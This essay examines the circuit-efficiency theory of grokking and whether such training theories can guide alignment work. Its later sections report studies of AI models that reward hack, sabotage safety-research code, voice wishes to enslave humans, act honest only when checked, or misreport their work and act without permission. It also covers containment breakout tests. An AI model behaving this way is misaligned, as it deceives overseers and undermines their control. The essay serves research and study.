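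They also warned that efficiency is not as well defined when circuits don't get every training example right. Suppose each example has two possible answers, and a circuit favours the right one 99% of the time, always by the same logit gap *g*. Its average loss is

$$0.99\log(1+e^{-g}) + 0.01\log(1+e^{g}),$$

which is lowest when *g* is log 99, or about 4.6. Beyond that, larger logits increase the loss even without weight decay, because the circuit becomes too confident in its mistakes. For a circuit that is right 90% of the time, the best gap is only about 2.2. We can still compare the norms that the two circuits need for equal logits, but the comparison no longer tells us which one training will favour.

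As for size alone, Shah's forecast was that larger networks would behave in much the same way in most respects.

### Do larger networks need more data or less?

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, a team at Tsinghua University tested how network size affects the learning of addition modulo 113. They trained one-layer transformers of seven widths on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs, with 11 random starting points for each combination. Networks that represented each symbol with 64 numbers generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 pairs, while those with 32 numbers needed 4,000. The team concluded that the critical dataset size falls as networks grow. But they started each run from random weights and measured its final accuracy, so larger networks may simply have learned faster.

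They also measured how much each network could memorise by training it on all 12,769 pairs with random answers. They gave 50 + 100 and 100 + 50 the same random answer, which the DeepMind team had not done. Wider networks could store more. Combining the two trends gave them a new prediction about double descent on small datasets:

1. A very small network can't store all the training answers, so it learns part of the general rule.
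2. A somewhat larger network can store them all, and memorising is still the more efficient option, so test accuracy falls.
3. In a larger network still, the critical size drops below the size of the dataset, and test accuracy rises again.

With enough data, the second stage should disappear, and in the team's experiments the dip in test accuracy did tend to appear when there was less training data. They also predicted that a harder rule would make the dip more pronounced, and it did when they replaced *a* + *b* with (*a* + *b*)². The theory of Varma and colleagues doesn't imply that the critical size falls with width, so the team had to measure this trend before using it to derive new predictions. Those predictions were for nearly the same task.

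The opposite trend appeared on text. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained small transformers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To produce grokking, they made the starting weights ten times larger than usual and used weak weight decay. The network soon fitted its training reviews, but its accuracy on other reviews stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, when it jumped to about 87%. When they varied the width from 16 to 256, wider networks generally needed a larger share of the reviews to reach 80% accuracy.

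Differences in the set-up may explain the disagreement. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.001% per step, and would alone need about 230,000 steps to undo the tenfold enlargement. Much of the delay may therefore come from the enlarged initial weights, as *Omnigrok* would suggest. Both enlarged weights and greater width can also keep a network in the lazy regime, so wider networks could need more data if random starting features are poor at judging reviews.

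The two teams also used "critical size" to mean different things. Zhu and colleagues mean the smallest dataset that gives a chosen test accuracy, and they say that their phenomenon and settings differ from those of Varma and colleagues. Judging a review doesn't follow an exact rule, as addition does, so there may be no single generalising circuit whose efficiency stays constant as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their result reflects how hard it is to learn a language task in such a simple set-up, and they don't expect it to carry over to large language models.

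One could test the first explanation by training addition networks of different widths with the enlarged weights and weak weight decay. If wider networks then needed more pairs, the cause would be the set-up rather than the text. Neither trend is evidence for or against circuit efficiency itself, because greater width might reduce the norm needed for memorising, generalising or both, and the theory doesn't specify which effect should be larger.

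### Reasoning in two steps

The theory had more success in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), in which Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to others. If Ann's boss is Bob and Bob's home town is Leeds, the network should be able to complete "Ann's boss's home town is". They trained it on all the basic facts and some of the conclusions that follow from two facts, then tested it on other such conclusions.

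In one run, the training set contained 7.2 conclusions for each basic fact available for two-step reasoning. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, when its test accuracy was still below 10%. Test accuracy was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many training steps.

Wang and colleagues explained this by counting how many items each circuit has to store. For two-step reasoning, the training data had about 38,000 basic facts and 274,000 conclusions drawn from them. A memorising circuit has to store both the facts and the conclusions, about 312,000 items. A generalising circuit looks up one fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each basic fact, or 76,000 items. With 18 conclusions per fact instead of about seven, memorising would take about 722,000 items, while generalising would still take at most 76,000.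 As this account implies, networks generalised sooner when there were more conclusions per fact, and with 18 per fact there was hardly any delay.

They then kept the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities. The gap between fitting the training data and generalising stayed about the same, so they concluded that previous work was wrong to emphasise a critical dataset size. However, they measured this gap in epochs, and an epoch takes more steps when there is more data. Changing the number of entities also changes the task. In modular addition, a generalising circuit has nothing new to store when another pair is added to the training data. Here, each new entity adds 20 facts that both the generalising and memorising circuits must store. Doubling the number of entities therefore doubles the amount both must store and leaves their relative efficiency unchanged. The result contradicts the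 idea that dataset size always matters, but we would expect it from circuit efficiency.

However, the counting argument does not reproduce ungrokking. A generalising circuit needs a second copy only of facts that occur as the second step of some training conclusion, and there can't be more such facts than conclusions. So memorising never takes less storage than generalising, however few conclusions remain in the training set. A critical ratio could exist only if the generalising circuit's other parts also took significant storage, but Wang and colleagues assume that they take a negligible amount. They also found that stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner, but this was already known from arithmetic, and several rival theories would predict it too.

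Inspecting the network gave more specific support. The upper layers should have no copy of facts that never appeared as a second step in the training data, and the network failed on such facts even after 2 million training steps. When Wang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share weights, the network slowly learned to use these facts. They also tried larger models, which learned in fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way, as Shah had expected.

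### Why in-context learning fades

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Varma and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Aaditya Singh and others in which this ability emerged and then gave way to answers stored in the weights, but stayed strong with weight decay. Varma and colleagues conjectured that circuit efficiency explains this too, since in-context learning is a general method and weight decay should favour it if the dataset is large enough.

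A later paper by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, complicates the conjecture. The team trained two-layer transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled pictures and a third to label, which always showed the same character as one of the first two. Each character kept its label throughout training, so a network could either read the label from the prompt or remember it. To tell which it was doing, the team swapped the two labels in the prompt.

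Early in training, the networks followed the swapped labels. Later they gave the original labels, but only when a character's original label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Without it, they did little better than chance. The final strategy is therefore a hybrid, in which the networks use learned pairings of characters and labels to select from the labels in the prompt.

The early and final strategies also share much of their mechanism. When the team put the final second-layer weights into networks from earlier in training, the networks' behaviour hardly changed, so the switch between strategies must take place in the first layer. Networks struggled to learn from data that required in-context learning, but learned quickly once the team gave them second-layer weights from a network that had already settled on the hybrid. The hybrid therefore helps in-context learning to emerge before displacing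 it.

These results don't test the conjecture directly, because the team did not compare different strengths of weight decay. But they make it hard to assign each strategy its own norm, as the two-circuit model does. That model also has no way for one circuit to help the other develop.

The conjecture is also hard to reconcile with DeepMind's explanation of grokking without weight decay, which is that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits. If in-context learning is the more efficient strategy, this tendency should help preserve it even without weight decay, yet it fades. The tendency may be too weak, or in-context learning may not be more efficient. In-context learning may also fit the training data slightly less well, in which case it could fade despite being more efficient.

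Singh and colleagues built this last possibility into a small mathematical model, in which the early strategy has a slightly higher final loss. The model implied that in-context learning would last if they removed this disadvantage. They suspected that the disadvantage came from having to match two different drawings of the same character, so they made the third picture identical to the matching one in the prompt. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in 12-layer transformers after a similar change. They derived this successful prediction without using circuit efficiency. The result doesn't rule out an effect of efficiency, since matching identical pictures may also take less norm.

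Researchers could test the theory directly with two datasets the team already had, one that only in-context learning could solve and another that only the hybrid could solve. They could measure the norm each strategy needs to produce the same logits, then predict how weight decay should affect the outcome when both strategies are possible.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Grokking is hard even to define in language-model pretraining, because the model sees most of the text only once and nobody divides its later tasks into training and test examples.

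Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a passage of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. They reported "local" grokking, in which the model memorises a group of passages and only later improves on benchmark questions about similar material, but they did not find grokking in the model as a whole.

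Part of this pattern arises because Li and colleagues grouped questions that the model began to answer consistently correctly at the same checkpoint. The model must have got each question wrong at the checkpoint before, so the grouping guarantees a sharp rise in accuracy. It doesn't guarantee a delay between memorising the passages and that rise, but the team matched passages to questions by text similarity, so a comparison with random matches would be needed to tell whether learning the passages had anything to do with the later improvement. A low loss on a passage also doesn't prove that the model memorised it, since Li and colleagues note that loss can be low on text the model has not yet seen.

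Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, further object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so the changes may not come from pretraining alone. Muckatira and colleagues instead trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on web text and tested them without fine-tuning. Each test used a pair of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers divided the pairs by whether the phrase being tested had appeared word for word in the training text.

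The models took longer to reach 80% accuracy on unseen phrases than on phrases they had seen. To test whether chance could explain this delay, the team compared it with the delays from 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs. The delay was significant for five of the six types of grammar that met their selection criteria. They excluded the sixth, which showed no delay, from the main analysis.

The random divisions control for the size of the two groups but not for the difficulty of the phrases. Phrases that occur in web text tend to contain common words, which a model learns early, so it might do better on them even if it had never seen those exact phrases. The models also had not fitted the seen phrases perfectly when the delay began. The experiment is good evidence that grammatical ability spreads gradually from familiar phrases to unfamiliar ones, but much weaker evidence that one circuit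 replaces another. It also doesn't measure how much norm either circuit would need.

### Extension, borrowed vocabulary or contradiction

A result extends the theory if researchers used the relative efficiency of circuits to predict something in a new setting and then observed it. Many of these studies borrow terms such as "grokking" and "critical size" without measuring efficiency. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* both extends the theory and borrows its terms, applying "ungrokking" to networks that never generalised. The strongest extension is also the closest to the original experiments.

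| Result | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Double descent on small datasets, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* | Confirmed extension | The team derived it from the critical size and memory capacity, but tested it only on modular arithmetic |
| Faster generalisation with more conclusions per fact, Wang and colleagues | Partial extension | Relative efficiency explains the trend, but they counted facts instead of measuring norm, and the count gives no ungrokking |
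| No effect of dataset size at a fixed ratio, Wang and colleagues | Contradicts a general rule about dataset size, not circuit efficiency | New entities give both circuits more to store |
| Larger networks need more film reviews, Zhu and colleagues | Borrowed vocabulary | Their "critical size" is a threshold for test accuracy, not the point where two circuits are equally efficient |
| In-context learning shares machinery with the strategy that replaces it, Singh and colleagues | Contradicts the two-circuit model | The strategies help each other and have no separate norms; the conjecture about weight decay remains untested |
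| "Local" grokking in OLMoE, Li and colleagues | Borrowed vocabulary | The grouping of questions guarantees the sharp rise, and low loss need not mean memorisation |
| Delayed learning of unseen phrases, Muckatira and colleagues | Borrowed vocabulary, as an explicit analogy | The delay is real, but the experiment does not identify competing circuits |

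## Whether such successes justify relying on explanations in alignment work

Grokking is a small-scale example of a problem faced by alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Different solutions can fit the same training data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 tasks, checks every report the model gives of what it did, and rewards honest ones. A model that is always honest would get full reward, but so would one that is honest only when it expects a check. The company couldn't use the training results to distinguish the two. With a theory of which solution training favours, it could predict how the model would behave when nobody can check.

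Varma told Filan in 2024 that the core hope of a science of deep learning is to learn what kinds of program a training process tends to find. Researchers could then work out how a network will behave in a new situation. He contrasted this with taking apart one particular network, which researchers can do only once it exists.

Varma gave two reasons why an alignment researcher might have cared about grokking in 2021. A grokking network seems to behave normally and then suddenly generalises very differently, which resembles the feared scenario in which an AI system cooperates until it realises that it could take power. Grokking was also one of the most confusing facts about deep learning, and explaining it might show how real networks generalise. Varma was interested for the second reason.

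Filan doubted that grokking deserved so much attention, since it happened in toy settings and, as far as he knew, nobody had observed it in training runs that people care about. His doubt is hard to answer if the reason for studying grokking is its surface resemblance to a model suddenly turning on its developers. A grokking network changes because its weights change, and it gets better at the task it was trained for. A model that cooperates only while it is weak could turn on its developers without any change to its weights, because its circumstances had changed.

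The second reason holds up against Filan's objection only if the explanation of grokking applies to larger networks. When a commenter asked whether the DeepMind team would study the effect of network size, Shah replied for Varma and colleagues that they were moving on, because the work had taken longer than expected and was "less useful for alignment than we hoped". He still thought the theory was right, and he wasn't very surprised that it had been less useful. They had expected such research to produce a few valuable results among many that lead nowhere, or to need a lot more progress before it helped with practical proposals.

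### From a toy experiment to a decision

To rely on the circuit-efficiency theory when training a model that could do harm, a developer would have to accept four claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. The theory correctly explains the toy network.
2. The same mechanism operates in networks of the size and kind that companies train.
3. It also determines the behaviour that worries the developer, such as deception.
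4. The theory is precise enough to tell the developer what to change, or when to stop.

The successful prediction of ungrokking is evidence mainly about the toy network. It also slightly supports the claim about larger networks, since a theory that correctly predicts new behaviour is less likely to have fit one experiment by chance. But attempts to apply the theory to text and to in-context learning have had mixed results, and a confirmed prediction about addition can't outweigh them.

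In his reply to the commenter, Shah estimated how much work it would take to support that claim. He thought a strong engineer could measure within two weeks how the critical dataset size changes with the number of layers, and that his own team could perhaps do it within a day. Turning the measurements into a general rule might take months or years. For example, deeper networks might need a lower learning rate, and the trend might reverse once the researchers made that adjustment.

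The efficiency argument also may not apply to dishonesty. In modular addition, more data favours the generalising circuit because the memorising circuit has to store every new answer. A model that is honest only when it expects a check doesn't need to store 10,000 answers, because it too follows a general rule, and that rule may cover an extra task without storing anything more. The theory's best-confirmed result therefore gives the company no reason to think that more training tasks of the same kind would make its model honest. Tasks on which this rule and a rule of consistent honesty lead to different reports would help, but the company could work that out without a theory of grokking.

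A developer who accepted the theory would know that too small a dataset favours memorising, but the theory is not precise enough for them to work out how small that is.

Some invented probabilities show how little the confirmed prediction can do for the whole chain. Suppose a reader gives the first claim a probability of 50%, and the others 50%, 30% and 30%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability of all four is

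$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \approx 0.02.$$

If ungrokking raises the first figure to 80%, the result is still under 4%. Complete certainty about the toy network would raise the result to only 4.5%. Further experiments on modular addition can't raise it much above that, but even a rough test of the other claims might.

Varma had already worked on a method that failed at the third claim. Contrast-consistent search is meant to extract what a language model believes from its internal activity. Its starting point is that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, so that

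$$P(X) = 1 - P(\text{not } X).$$

Researchers train a probe (a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity) to give opposite and confident answers to a statement and its negation. They hope the probe's answers will then show whether the network represents the statement as true.

Varma told Filan that when his team added the word "banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "shed" to the other half, the probe could end up sorting the reviews by these words instead of by whether the stated sentiment was correct. The training score provably can't prevent this, because reversing a successful probe's answers on any subset of statements leaves its score unchanged. A political party's beliefs would pass the consistency test as well as the model's own. The premise about probability was correct and the probe satisfied it, but a developer who used the probe as a lie detector could have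 been measuring almost anything.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can avoid much of this chain by testing explanations of training directly on language models, and on behaviour that matters for safety. The best-known case began with an unexpected result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. It contained 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans.

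Fine-tuning on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone wasn't the cause. The model seems to have learned something from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published did not expect a few thousand examples of bad code to affect a model's views on human freedom. This is a good measure of the state of the theory, because what researchers had learned about training from grokking and other small experiments did not lead them to foresee the result.

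Turner and colleagues then looked at when the change happens. They fine-tuned models on other kinds of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. To make the process easy to follow, they restricted fine-tuning to a single small addition to one layer. For an internal signal *x*, the layer's output gains the term

$$b\,(a \cdot x),$$

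where *a* and *b* are vectors that fine-tuning adjusts. The vector *a* determines when the addition is active, and *b* the direction in which it pushes the network. During training, *b* turned sharply within a short stretch of steps. The tendency to give misaligned answers emerged at around the same point, most visibly when the team scaled up the size of the addition.

A sudden change of this kind looks like grokking, but the resemblance may be superficial. These models typically went through their data only once, so they had no long period of memorising the answers without generalising, as happens in grokking. The turn in *b* helps researchers find the moment to study, but it doesn't explain why the model learns to be bad in general when being bad at medicine would have been enough.

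Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, and their answer is close to circuit efficiency. They trained a model to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Compared with this narrow solution, the general one reached a lower loss for the same parameter norm, and random disturbances to the weights harmed it less. Varma had suggested to Filan that robustness to interference might be another kind of efficiency, besides norm.

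This may be the best evidence that the idea behind the grokking theory can help explain how language models behave. But it explains a result that was already known, and the favoured solution in this case is the unwanted one. Generalising is desirable in modular addition only because the experimenters want the network to add.

The comparison could yield an advance prediction. Let $L_N$ and $L_G$ be the losses of the narrow and general solutions at the same norm, and $K_N$ and $K_G$ the amounts by which they change the model's answers on other subjects. If the penalty on such changes has strength β, the narrow solution becomes the cheaper one when

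$$\beta > \frac{L_N - L_G}{K_G - K_N}.$$

With invented losses of 1.02 and 1.00, and changes of 0.01 and 0.20, the threshold is about 0.11. Researchers could measure the four quantities in one model, publish the threshold, and then train new models with penalties on either side of it. A success would be more useful to a developer than ungrokking, because the prediction would be numerical and concern a harmful behaviour. A failure would also be informative, since it might mean that training does not settle on the solution with the lower penalised loss in the time available.

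### Inoculation prompting

An account of what training reinforces has already led to an intervention that developers can use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model changes less in general when its prompt already explains the behaviour it is being trained on. In a simple test, they fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters, with a prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt after training, the model answered in English but still in capitals.

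The cross-entropy loss suggests why. If the model gives the training answer a probability *p*, the pressure to raise that answer's logit is 1 − *p*. Suppose a model would begin its answer with a Spanish word 1% of the time without the prompt and 95% of the time with it. The pressure is then 0.99 without the prompt and 0.05 with it. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the pressure to use them stays high.

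Tan and colleagues found that the method also reduced emergent misalignment. This was a less novel prediction than the one in the Spanish test, because Betley and colleagues had already shown that giving a harmless reason for writing insecure code prevents the misalignment.

Anthropic ran a more realistic test. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information on how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results instead of showing it the right answers. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking. Around the time the model learned to cheat, its scores on every misalignment test got worse. When given the chance to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12%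 of the time.

The team repeated the training with a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75–90% lower. The model was rewarded for nearly the same behaviour in both experiments, so what it learned must have depended on how the prompt presented that behaviour.

This is strong evidence that the intervention works, but much weaker evidence about why. The argument from 1 − *p* fits fine-tuning on fixed answers, but in reinforcement learning, a prompt that permits cheating can make the model cheat more often at first, which gives training more cheating to reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues prefer an explanation based on meaning, in which the prompt breaks the association between cheating and being a bad actor. Both accounts imply that the method works, just as theories based on norm and on the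 number of bits both imply ungrokking.

A developer can act on the result without choosing between the two explanations, because the experiment tested the intervention on the behaviour of concern, in training environments like those used for real products. The explanation matters when the developer wants to know where the method will stop working. For instance, a model trained to cheat with permission might, after release, receive instructions that sound like permission. The two explanations could predict different behaviour in that case, and a 90% reduction on existing tests doesn't show which prediction is right.

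### When a toy model leads somewhere

Not all research on toy models has been as disappointing as the DeepMind team found grokking. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. One of their toy networks stored five features in two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so activating one feature also activates each neighbour at about 31% of its strength. When features are rarely active together, the gain from storing more of them outweighs this interference.

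The toy model suggested that the activity inside a language model might be a mixture of many such features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers then built sparse autoencoders, networks that try to separate the mixture. *Quick Paper Review* argues that these toy models have been more productive than all of deep-learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, also used them and found a feature associated with toxic characters that strongly controls emergent misalignment and can help predict which models will show it.

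Researchers did not have to trust the toy model's pentagon to get these benefits, because the model gave them an idea for a tool that they could test on language models. If circuit efficiency proves useful for alignment, it will probably also be by suggesting what to measure in a large model, as it may have done for narrow and general misalignment.

Even this route is unreliable. Varma was leading DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders when he spoke to Filan. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler probes detected harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave the autoencoders lower priority. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would no longer aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, and would instead choose problems that bear directly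 on making advanced AI safe, try simple methods first and measure progress on tasks where success is easy to check.

Nanda had led the work that reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, so the change of direction carries some weight. He and his colleagues still accepted curiosity-driven research, but they wanted it to end in a test of whether the insight helps with something. By that standard, the circuit-efficiency work lacked a final experiment, because the team confirmed what the theory implied about grokking but never used it to improve the behaviour of a model that anyone relies on. The pragmatic approach also has a drawback. Results on a task that is easy to check today may be weak evidence about a future model that can recognise tests, which is the situation where a correct theory of training would be most valuable.

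### What a safety case for training would need

Varma told Filan that developers may eventually need "a strong positive argument for why the system is safe", not just a lack of evidence that it is unsafe. Other industries call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

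In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from deployment to training. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each level of capability brings new complexity.

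The first guidelines are mostly about safeguards and records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several of them. Developers should remove flawed tasks from the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and attack their own containment systems to find gaps. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor them live with a system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model's later use inside or outside the company would need a separate argument.

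Most of these measures limit the damage a badly trained model can do, or help people notice it. The advice not to reward cheating, however, depends on a view of what training reinforces, and the Anthropic experiments give that advice good support. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. Such recognition raises the earlier problem of a model that is honest only when it expects a check. No theory of training yet provides a number for these thresholds, so developers have to choose one by judgement.

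It would be hard to use the circuit-efficiency theory to support a claim such as "another month of this training will not make the model deceptive". The DeepMind team could compare the two circuits because it had networks that contained only one or the other. The equivalent here would be to train one frontier model that is reliably honest and another that deceives whenever it can get away with it. This would be expensive and possibly dangerous, and it would require a way to verify that the first model is honest, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve. Measurements on small models would be cheaper, but the safety case would then need an argument that the results also hold for frontier models.

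The broader programme of learning mechanics wouldn't fill this gap soon either. *Quick Paper Review* points out that the programme doesn't aim to identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so it couldn't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one.

In place of a theory, developers test models after training them. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Compared with the previous model, it was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI now hopes to train the same base model further and use it for future versions. If the next version passes the tests, it may have become more honest, or it may only have learned to pass them. No current theory of which solutions training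 favours is good enough to help OpenAI decide between these possibilities. Thezvi doubts that the proposed safety cases would be sufficient, but thinks that a full version of them would be far better than current practice.

OpenAI does not rely on such a theory. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolating its models during research. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, this is evidence that the containment works against models of that strength. The test requires no explanation of how training shaped the models, but OpenAI has to repeat it for each more capable model, and can do so only once that model exists.
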